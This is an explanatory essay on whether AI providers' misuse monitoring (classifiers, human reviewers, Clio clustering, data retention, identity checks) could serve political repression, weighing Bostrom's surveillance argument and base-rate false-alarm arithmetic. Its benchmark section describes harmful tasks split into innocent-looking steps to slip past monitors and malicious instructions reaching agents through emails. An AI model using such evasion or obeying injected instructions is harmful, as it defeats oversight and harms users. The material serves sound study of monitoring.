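# Can AI misuse prevention avoid becoming infrastructure for political repression?

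## What misuse monitoring is and why it raises political fears

Companies that run AI chatbots, or providers, check what people type and what the models answer for uses that their rules forbid. This misuse monitoring combines automated programs with human reviewers. The most important reason for it is to prevent catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, chiefly through biological, chemical, nuclear or major cyber attacks. Providers cannot know beforehand which users want to build a weapon, so their programs process everyone's conversations, including those of people who organise protests. This is not repressive by itself, but the fear is that a government could order or pressure a provider to look for protest organisers too.

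AI providers already monitor for much more than catastrophic misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers operations the company disrupted in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Scams and distillation have nothing to do with mass casualties. In some of the surveillance cases, the company caught people using Claude to build systems that identify and monitor dissidents, so misuse monitoring can work against repression as well as for it. Other safeguards are much narrower. Anthropic describes the protections it switched on with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

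### Four responses to a suspicious conversation

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores how well text fits a category such as help with a biological weapon. A high score produces a flag, a decision to block the conversation or have it reviewed. What happens after a flag varies widely, and people arguing about monitoring often fail to distinguish the possibilities.

The mildest response is refusal, where the model or a filter around it withholds the answer. Nothing about the user has to leave the company, and an innocent person loses only an answer. Closing an account goes further, because the provider has to connect conversations to an account and often connect accounts to each other. When Anthropic investigated a Russia-based group that was writing software for a drone swarm, it found nine linked accounts, eight of which the group had used only for ordinary freelance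 work. In its weapons cases, the company bans every account it can link to the actor, including accounts whose conversations may contain nothing prohibited.

A referral is the provider's own decision to give the police information about a user. The consequences then depend on people outside the company, who can question, search and arrest. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves the threshold undefined. In the remaining case, the government demands data through a warrant, subpoena or other legal order. This can happen even if the provider never flagged the user, thought them harmless and has a strict policy on referrals, because it may still hold the conversations the order covers.

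A good argument for refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen therefore does not justify reporting users to the police, and evidence that such reports are dangerous does not show that the filter is dangerous too.

### The security argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the fullest case for watching everyone in order to stop a few, though it is not about chatbots. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough to build one.

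Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

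Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the dangerous idea. Controls on materials fail if the materials are already everywhere, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind getting caught. Changing enough people's motives to halve the "apocalyptic residual" (those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves) might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since in many scenarios a handful of attackers is enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. Much of the argument depends on this figure, which is a supposition.

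The remaining option is preventive policing, by which Bostrom means monitoring people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs classify what the wearer is doing, and suspicious recordings go to a human officer who decides how to respond. Monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning, Bostrom considers building the capacity early and leaving most of it unused.

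Misuse monitoring follows the same sequence of program, reviewer and response, but a chatbot provider sees only what passes through its service. It is closer to one of Bostrom's more modest proposals, in which a few closely watched companies produce synthetic DNA for customers and the public cannot buy the machines that make it.

Bostrom concedes that such powers carry serious dangers. Better means of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who believe that everything is on the record might become guarded and conventional. Even a system on standby carries the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", whatever its builders intend. Bostrom suggests reducing that risk by requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates and letting each see only what it needs,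 but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. He also replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. He gives no verdict on the overall balance and treats the hypothesis itself as an open question.

The argument applies only if a technology really is that destructive and that easy to use. It also supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of; Bostrom's definition mentions more than 99 per cent of the population. Organising a protest doesn't qualify, since protests have supporters. But the equipment could still be used against protesters, because the cameras on the tag would record a meeting of activists as clearly as a bomb workshop.

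### How real the danger is now

In biology, the best experimental evidence suggests that AI gives beginners modest help, though the models tested are now well over a year old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. For eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about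 1.4-fold, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This result does not rule out that AI gives novices dangerous help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The models ran without safety classifiers, which makes the weak result somewhat more reassuring. But the trial tested novices, not trained biologists, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

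Developers rate newer models as more dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which summarises the company's tests before release, treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2". Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity now holds back novel weapons. These are a developer's judgements about what its own product could contribute, and they don't estimate how many people would try to make such weapons or how many of those would succeed.

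The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. However, the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test does not show that a member of the public could break into a defended company this way, and a breached company network is not a mass-casualty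 event.

Anthropic has also found suspicious biology research among its real users. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* says that the company's September report includes five case studies and that the company banned accounts. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic shut down the research even though it could not determine whether it was legitimate, since work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen.

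All this makes a reasonable case for some monitoring of biology and hacking, and the case has become stronger during 2026, though none of it amounts to Bostrom's black ball. The ambiguous biology cases matter most for the political question, because in them a provider acted on what a lawful activity might lead to. That seems defensible when the activity is engineering a pathogen and the penalty is a closed account, but it would be much harder to defend if officials applied the same rule to people planning a march.

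### What would make monitoring an infrastructure of repression

Political repression is a state's use of threats, punishment or obstruction against lawful opposition. An infrastructure for it is a standing set of tools and routines that serves whoever controls it, regardless of what its builders intended. Such an infrastructure combines the capacities to identify people, keep records on them, infer their intentions, and act on those inferences. In Anthropic's own cases, all four capacities are used for purposes that few people would object to.

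The company used account data and flagged content to identify one user as a Chinese defence researcher. It needed records to understand a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons, because the group had split its work across many sessions so that no single one revealed the purpose. It relied mostly on inference in the case of a Russian procurement manager, whose price requests and supplier searches each looked ordinary and became suspicious only as a pattern. The company then banned accounts and, in some cases, passed information to public and private partners.

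A government hunting for the organisers of a protest would want to do the same things as a provider looking for misuse. It would want to know who the organisers are and what they said last month, and it would have to guess what they intend, since drafting a leaflet and asking about bus routes are ordinary requests. These capacities do the most harm in combination. A searchable archive of requests under real names would help a government far more than a filter that blocks a request and stores nothing, even if the provider had never flagged anybody in the archive.

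Governments have other ways to watch people, but Anthropic says in a passage quoted by KEYT, a television station, that chatbot providers will continue to gain "threat-relevant visibility" that even governments lack. The company means this as a point in favour of monitoring, but it is also a reason for a government to want access.

Whether a particular system could become such an infrastructure depends on its details, and four questions bring them out.

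- What does it look for? Instructions for growing a pathogen are a fairly definite target. "Extremism" is one that officials can stretch.
- What does it keep, for how long, and under whose name? This settles how much there is to misuse later.
- Who can obtain it? The answer has to include police forces and courts as well as the provider's own staff, and any foreign government with power over the company.
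- Who can change the rules? Anthropic recently launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Hardly anyone will mind that addition, but a provider under political pressure could add a target in the same way.

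## How AI companies detect misuse

AI companies' monitoring systems differ in what they look for and how much data they keep. Some check a single exchange for weapons knowledge. Others, backed by human reviewers, are meant to infer a person's intentions from many conversations. Both kinds can run on the same chat, and the user can't tell which one was triggered.

### One conversation, from message to appeal

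Suppose a woman campaigning to close the chemical plant near her home asks ChatGPT how far the chlorine stored there would drift if a tank ruptured. Her question is sensible, but a saboteur might ask it too.

The first safeguard is the model itself. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions or planning help that could enable violence, and to answer neutral questions about violence, leaving out operational detail where necessary. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's automated detection tools, which analyse users' behaviour as well as content. They include classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a case in steps before giving a verdict), hash matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files) and blocklists of banned items. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists "monitoring any Content submitted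 or exchanged on our platforms" among the ways the company prevents misuse.

The campaigner's question might score high enough to be flagged. Classifiers often flag harmless material. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, found that the company's classifiers at the time wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV, programmers' questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players' discussions of how much damage a sword does.

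At OpenAI, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can then decide that the user broke the rules, that they might commit violence, or that the case needs a closer look, or can dismiss it. The campaigner's earlier chats about public hearings and safety regulations would probably clear her, but the reviewer would also learn from them which campaign she belongs to.

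OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI pays contractors to read users' chats. The same month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in their position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI misled users about privacy. The alleged reviewing may have little to do with misuse, since AI companies also pay people to rate answers. But someone who has told a chatbot about an illegal strike has reason to care how many people can read it, whatever their purpose.

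OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the penalties that can follow a review as warnings, limits on sharing, and restricted or terminated access. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and whether the user has offended before. The company claims zero tolerance for the use of its services to help with violence. In those cases it bans all of the user's accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further and can refer them to the police.

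A user banned by OpenAI can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI says it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome. It says only that it "may" notify people of its reasons for a ban. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users there stronger rights, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes two of them, an internal complaints procedure and out-of-court dispute settlement. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned accounts. None of these procedures helps the campaigner if a reviewer reads her history and dismisses the flag, because she has no decision to appeal and OpenAI doesn't promise to tell her that anyone looked.

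### A filter made from a written list

The best-documented narrow filter is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the filter should allow and what it should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemical weapons example in which allowed requests include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, while blocked requests include help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production.

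Anthropic uses the list to train a classifier. A language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests writes many questions covering every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating and rephrasing the existing ones, and the researchers add a pool of harmless text. They then train a language model on the labelled examples to tell harmful from harmless text. To avoid flagging innocent users, the permitted half of the list is as important as the forbidden half, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could easily learn to flag all chemistry. Sharma and colleagues collected the harmless text from contractors rather than from users' chats, so building the filter required no archive of real conversations.

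The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and it cut the answer off once that estimate passed a threshold.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, which works in two stages. As Claude writes, it produces a large set of internal numbers. A "linear probe" takes a weighted sum of these numbers, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to produce the numbers anyway. Training smooths the score over 16 tokens so that one alarming word is not enough to flag a whole answer. When the probe's score is high, a larger classifier reads both sides of the exchange, and the final decision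 is based on a weighted average of the two scores (55 per cent probe, 45 per cent classifier).

| | First version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the text | Separate input and output classifiers | A probe on every exchange; a larger classifier on about 5.5% of traffic |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% of queries |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

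The successor's refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, and the estimate of how much computation it uses comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Comparing the refusal rates probably overstates the new design's advantage. Cunningham and colleagues' own later implementation of the old two-classifier design refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38 per cent had other causes. Anthropic also describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two measures are nearly the same if hardly anyone is asking for weapons, but neither source reports how many of the refused queries were harmful.

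One refusal in 2,000 queries is a light burden, but it falls unevenly. The probe flagged legitimate scientific questions more often than the larger classifiers did, and a chemist will be refused far more often than a novelist.

A filter of this kind can work without knowing who the user is. It evaluates one exchange, blocks the answer or lets it through, and could then discard everything, though the company decides separately whether to do so.

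The list is easy to change, which Sharma and colleagues present as an advantage because the company can respond quickly to new threats. Since the training examples are invented, adding a new target doesn't even require past cases. Someone who controlled the list could add "planning an unlicensed demonstration" and run the same process, and the filter would then block help with marches. That would be censorship, but it wouldn't reveal the marchers' names unless the company also stored the flags with the accounts. An auditor allowed to read the list would spot the new entry immediately, which is much harder with a system whose rules exist only as examples or as reviewers' habits.

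### A monitor that judges intentions

Filters miss misuse that no single exchange reveals, such as the work of the weapons group in Yemen that split its requests across sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for storing data from its most capable models, since a company that analyses each interaction separately and then deletes the data will not see the connections. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) similarly argues that users' harmful "intentions" often become clear only when someone views many interactions together.

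The classifier for chemical weapons can compare an answer with a category, but a reviewer judging a person's intentions has to infer them from what the person has revealed. When the feared harm is violence, the most useful evidence is often political, including what the user is angry about, whom they blame, which groups they mention and which events they plan to attend. OpenAI notes that people discuss violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". A reviewer has to read the user's politics to separate the potentially dangerous discussions from the others, even if they then clear the user.

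A filter for requests about nerve agents works equally well whatever the user's political views, and any records it needed to keep would mostly concern chemistry. By contrast, a company that keeps months of conversations to judge whether people are dangerous also collects many political opinions, nearly all of them from people who pose no danger.

Looking across conversations doesn't always have this result. Anthropic's system for business customers searches a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen passwords, which are largely technical patterns. Political content comes in when a system searches a long history of conversations for something like violence or extremism. OpenAI's prohibited uses include threats, terrorism and weapons development, but also "illicit activity", which can cover a sit-in, and "destruction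 of property", which can cover spray-painting a slogan.

The broad monitor is arguably fairer than the filter. Unlike a filter with no memory, it can take into account that the person asking about a pathogen has spent a year writing a thesis on vaccines. It is also the only one of the two that could catch a patient attacker who never asks for much at once. Companies cite these benefits as their reason for keeping data they would otherwise delete. But a monitor's mistakes are more serious than a filter's, because they leave a named person under suspicion of planning violence rather than just without an answer.

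### Clio: from anonymous patterns to accounts

Providers can also study conversations in bulk without reading them individually. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues compare to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

Clio first has a language model summarise each conversation, for instance by stating the task the user wanted done. It converts the summaries into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, then sorts them into groups with a standard clustering method. A model gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse, from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy. A run over 100,000 conversations cost only $48.81.

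Clio protects privacy in four layers. The model leaves private details out of its summaries of conversations. Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model leaves private details out again when it describes the groups, and a final automated audit removes any description that still contains them. When Tamkin and colleagues checked a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the remaining groups. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee privacy mathematically, because the output is free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper by outside researchers, is about extracting private information from summaries of this kind.

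When Anthropic uses Clio to find misuse rather than for research, it switches off two of the four layers, the minimum group size and the final audit. A few authorised employees can see the results, which can be linked back to individual accounts. Anthropic intends this, because it has to identify accounts to ban them. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators traced the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

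In the months before the 2024 US general elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations relating to "U.S. politics, voting, democratic participation" and Clio to group them. Staff then reviewed the groups for unforeseen harms. Many groups were innocent, such as people asking how the American political system works. Others led to further Clio runs, some manual reading and the removal of accounts. Anthropic aimed to protect the elections from disinformation and impersonation, but most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which is generally legal but which its terms prohibited. A state suppressing its opponents would have a different purpose from a company enforcing its terms, but it would use the same technical steps of selecting conversations by political subject, grouping them by similarity and tracing them to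 accounts.

Clio is also not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse, Tamkin and colleagues note, because it finds patterns across many conversations. Such cases are the strongest reason for monitoring. Several hundred people preparing for the same march would form a cluster, but one person planning a poisoning would not.

The paper recognises the danger to civil liberties and lists some protections. Clio doesn't support analysis by geography, it works from summaries where possible, and Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone. These limits are useful, but they are all Anthropic's own rules, and the company could change them.

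### What the companies keep, and under whose name

For ordinary users, the main store of political information is their chat history. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that chats stay in the account until the user deletes them, and that the company then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days. Anthropic's consumer rules are similar, but its *How long do you store my data?* lists much longer retention periods for flagged chats. The table shows the retention rules as of late 2026.

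| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | In the account until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same |
| Temporary ChatGPT chats | Not applicable | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| Flagged consumer chats | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | No fixed maximum; longer than 30 days if security or the law requires it |
| Business traffic | At least 30 days for the most capable models | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, by default |
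| Approved business customers | Temporary option to have nothing stored | Option to keep content out of the logs |

An automated flag is enough to trigger Anthropic's longer retention periods, without human confirmation, and the policy contains no exception for chats that the user has deleted. A false alarm can therefore cause a conversation that would have been deleted in a month to be kept for two years. Anthropic can then keep the score for another five years, leaving a record that the user was flagged but not the conversation that could show the flag was wrong. The policy concerns personal data, so the score presumably stays attached to an account. Anthropic has applied the same two- and seven-year limits to flagged business chats. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even if the user has opted out, according to a clause of its privacy policy reproduced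 by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

Both companies reserve the right to keep data past their normal deletion periods when the law requires it. This happened on a large scale in 2025, when a court order in a case involving the *New York Times* overrode OpenAI's deletion schedule. The company still holds some user data from April to September of that year.

Business customers can negotiate better privacy terms. When companies use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs. It excludes approved customers' content from these logs under an arrangement it calls Zero Data Retention. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and it can withdraw the exemption from a particular customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

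In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, and required conversations with them to be stored for at least 30 days. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic promises the affected organisations that no employee can read their stored conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that every access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. Many customers objected anyway, especially in regulated industries. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can now use Claude Fable 5.2 without retention until the company finishes a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Real-time classifiers still check all traffic in the meantime.

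Under that new system, automated alerts go to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI is developing a comparable system, in which its employees would see an alert's category and severity but not the conversation behind it. Both designs show that a provider can look for patterns over time without its staff reading what people wrote. So far, both are for organisations such as banks and hospitals, so a campaigner with an ordinary ChatGPT account gets neither. They also do not protect employees from their employer, who receives the alerts.

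A stored conversation can reveal more about a particular person when the provider knows who holds the account, and for some uses companies now check official documents. Anthropic asks some users for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It may do this when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during "routine platform integrity checks". An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can consult them, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses them only to confirm identity and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and that it will not share them with anyone else except its fraud-prevention partners or where valid legal process requires it.

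OpenAI requires similar checks from security researchers who want cyber capabilities that it withholds from ordinary accounts. Biometric Update reports that applicants to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme must show government identification, again through Persona, and pass know-your-customer checks like those banks use. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Individual members need a paid plan and a physical security key, which OpenAI made compulsory for existing users from 1 October 2026.

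AI companies have a sound reason to check people's identity before giving them a tool that can break into computer networks, and a check limited to such tools affects few people. But routine checks on ordinary accounts link each user's chat history to a passport, including conversations from long before the check. Without that link, an investigator who obtains the history may still have to work out who wrote it.

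## Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

A provider that flags the campaigner who asked about the chlorine tank has raised a false alarm. How many innocent people it flags for each real attacker depends on how accurate the monitor is and how rare attackers are. For very rare harms, almost everyone flagged can be innocent even if the monitor correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people.

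### The formula

Three numbers determine how much a flag is worth as evidence. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all users who really are what the monitor is looking for. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those people that it flags, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of everyone else that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

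The numerator is the share of all users the monitor flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so the wrongly flagged share is roughly *f*. Most flags are then wrong unless *f* is about as small as *b*.

Psychologists call neglect of *b* the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict unethical actions by AI, illustrates it with a fairly common harm. Suppose 8 of 100 queries are malicious, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those and clears 90 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 7 malicious queries and 9 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. People planning mass violence are far rarer than 8 in 100, so if an equally accurate detector looked for them, an even larger share of its flags would be wrong.

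### An invented example

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. All the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one user in a million is planning serious violence, or 1,200 people. A monitor flags 90 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and keep 95 per cent of the true cases and 1 per cent of the false ones. The table also shows the results if only one user in 100 million is planning serious violence.

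| Planners among users | Stage | Planners flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Monitor alone | 1,080 | 1.2 million | 0.09% |
| One in a million | After human review | 1,026 | 12,000 | 7.9% |
| One in 100 million | Monitor alone | 11 | 1.2 million | 0.0009% |
| One in 100 million | After human review | 10 | 12,000 | 0.09% |

A precision of 8 per cent can still be useful. If one person in 13 on a list were planning an attack, most police forces would want the list, and a discreet check on each name might be reasonable, though an arrest would not be. At a precision of 0.09 per cent, the list contains nearly 1,200 innocent people for every planner, even though the monitor and the reviewers are as accurate as before.

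Human review rules out most of the false alarms in this example, but it is expensive. If the 1.2 million flags arrived in one week and each took five minutes to read, they would occupy 2,500 people full time.

The example also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the monitor's. This is optimistic, because reviewers see only the innocent conversations that look most dangerous. A thriller writer's detailed plan to poison a reservoir may mislead a person for the same reason the monitor flagged it. If reviewers kept 10 per cent of the false alarms instead of 1 per cent, 120,000 innocent people would remain flagged and precision would fall from 8 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. Reviewers are most useful when they have information the monitor lacked, such as the user's earlier conversations, so making them more accurate means letting them read more private chats.

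Another simplification is that the monitor classifies each user only once. If the 0.1 per cent false-positive rate applied to each conversation and the errors were independent, someone with 100 harmless conversations would have a 9.5 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. In reality, the errors would cluster. A historian of terrorism or an activist who writes about police violence may be flagged repeatedly, while someone who only asks for recipes may never be.

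### How AI monitors perform in tests

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents (models that can use tools such as email and web search). In some transcripts, the user splits a harmful task into a series of innocent-looking requests. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. Most monitors were language models that read along and scored each step for suspicion from 1 to 10. A score above a chosen threshold counted as a flag.

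In a test where about half the transcripts were harmful, most monitors caught between 78 and 96 per cent of the split-up tasks, using thresholds that flagged at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts. If there were one planner per million among 1.2 billion users, a monitor with a 95 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false-positive rate would flag 1,140 planners and 120 million other people. A stricter false-positive limit is hard to meet reliably. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the sample used to set the threshold, most of their main monitors could meet a 2 per cent false-positive limit in only a minority of the draws.

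These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary traffic, because most people's chats look much less like an attack than the benchmark's harmless transcripts do. Anthropic's weapons filter refused only 0.05 per cent of real queries, though it checks for specific content, which is an easier task.

Pramod and colleagues also tested how monitors respond when the agent refuses, by cutting harmful transcripts just before the agent's first harmful action and having it decline instead. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these conversations on most models. Monitors that judged the intent behind the whole conversation flagged 82 to 99 per cent on nearly every model. They typically gave the refusal a suspicion score above 8, apparently because they treated it as confirmation that the user had harmful intent.

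Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what the monitor is for. They do nothing to prevent harm, because the agent was about to refuse anyway. They may be justified if the monitor is meant to find dangerous people, since the user did make the requests. A provider that sets up a monitor to prevent harm and then forwards its flags to the police is now using it to find dangerous people, but with an error rate measured for preventing harm.

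Some flagged users had not made a suspicious request. One monitor gave the highest possible score to 63 per cent of the harmless transcripts in which the agent had ignored a malicious instruction written by someone other than the user. No threshold could separate these transcripts from the most dangerous ones, because both had the same score.

The benchmark is limited because a single language model wrote the agents' replies and the tools' outputs, and Pramod and colleagues caution that good results are not evidence of resistance to a deliberate attacker. They also discuss work by Koran and colleagues, who found that combining three different monitors brought 2.4 times the gain of combining three copies of one. This supports the point about independence, that a second check helps much more if it makes different mistakes from the first.

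### Predicting violence by other means

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to predict which patients will become violent. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people discharged from secure hospitals. A common measure of such tools is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later offends had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. For violent reoffending, the pooled results for four tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. A few studies also reported precision, the share of people flagged as high risk who went on to reoffend violently. It ranged from 30 to 74 per cent, but these patients' histories already made them much more likely to be violent than the general public. The reviewers judged 49 of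 the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias.

Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, turns precision into a "number needed to detain", the number of people a hospital would have to hold to prevent one violent act. It equals 1 divided by the precision. Buchanan took a well-known tool that detects 73 per cent of violent patients and wrongly flags 37 per cent of the others. If 10 per cent of patients would become violent, the hospital would have to detain about five to prevent one act. For assaults that involve a weapon or cause serious injury, with a base rate of 3.6 per cent, it would have to detain 15, and still 13 if the tool were 20 per cent better at detection. At a base rate of one in a million, a hospital using the original tool would have to detain about half a million people.

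For a harm as rare as homicide, the number of false alarms becomes absurd. The Conversation's *Are you really at risk of attack by someone with schizophrenia* quotes the psychiatrist Christopher Ryan's calculation that, with another well-evaluated tool, 4,117 patients would have to be detained for a year to try to prevent one killing, and that one in every 22,421 "low-risk" patients would still kill somebody.

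Buchanan gives two reasons to doubt that better methods will solve the problem. Combining several tools doesn't seem to help, perhaps because they rely on much the same facts about a person's past. Whether a given person commits violence may also depend partly on chance, in which case no amount of data would be enough to predict who will.

Machine learning has not removed the difficulty in the closest medical parallel, predicting suicide and self-harm. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and found the algorithms no better than traditional questionnaires. They then considered an algorithm whose detection rate is ten times its false-positive rate. Of people whom a hospital has treated for self-harm, 16 per cent harm themselves again within a year, and 66 per cent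 of the algorithm's warnings about this group would be right. If it predicted suicide in the general population, 0.1 per cent of its warnings would be right. Spittal and colleagues also warn that studies with equal numbers of cases and non-cases make precision look much better than it is. The same warning applies to quoting an AI monitor's raw accuracy on a balanced benchmark.

The evidence on political violence is weaker still. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) found 20 studies of six tools, with 1,106 participants. In every study that tested whether scores matched violence, the researchers already knew who had been violent. None assessed people first and then waited to see what they did. The reviewers advise against basing important security decisions on the tools alone.

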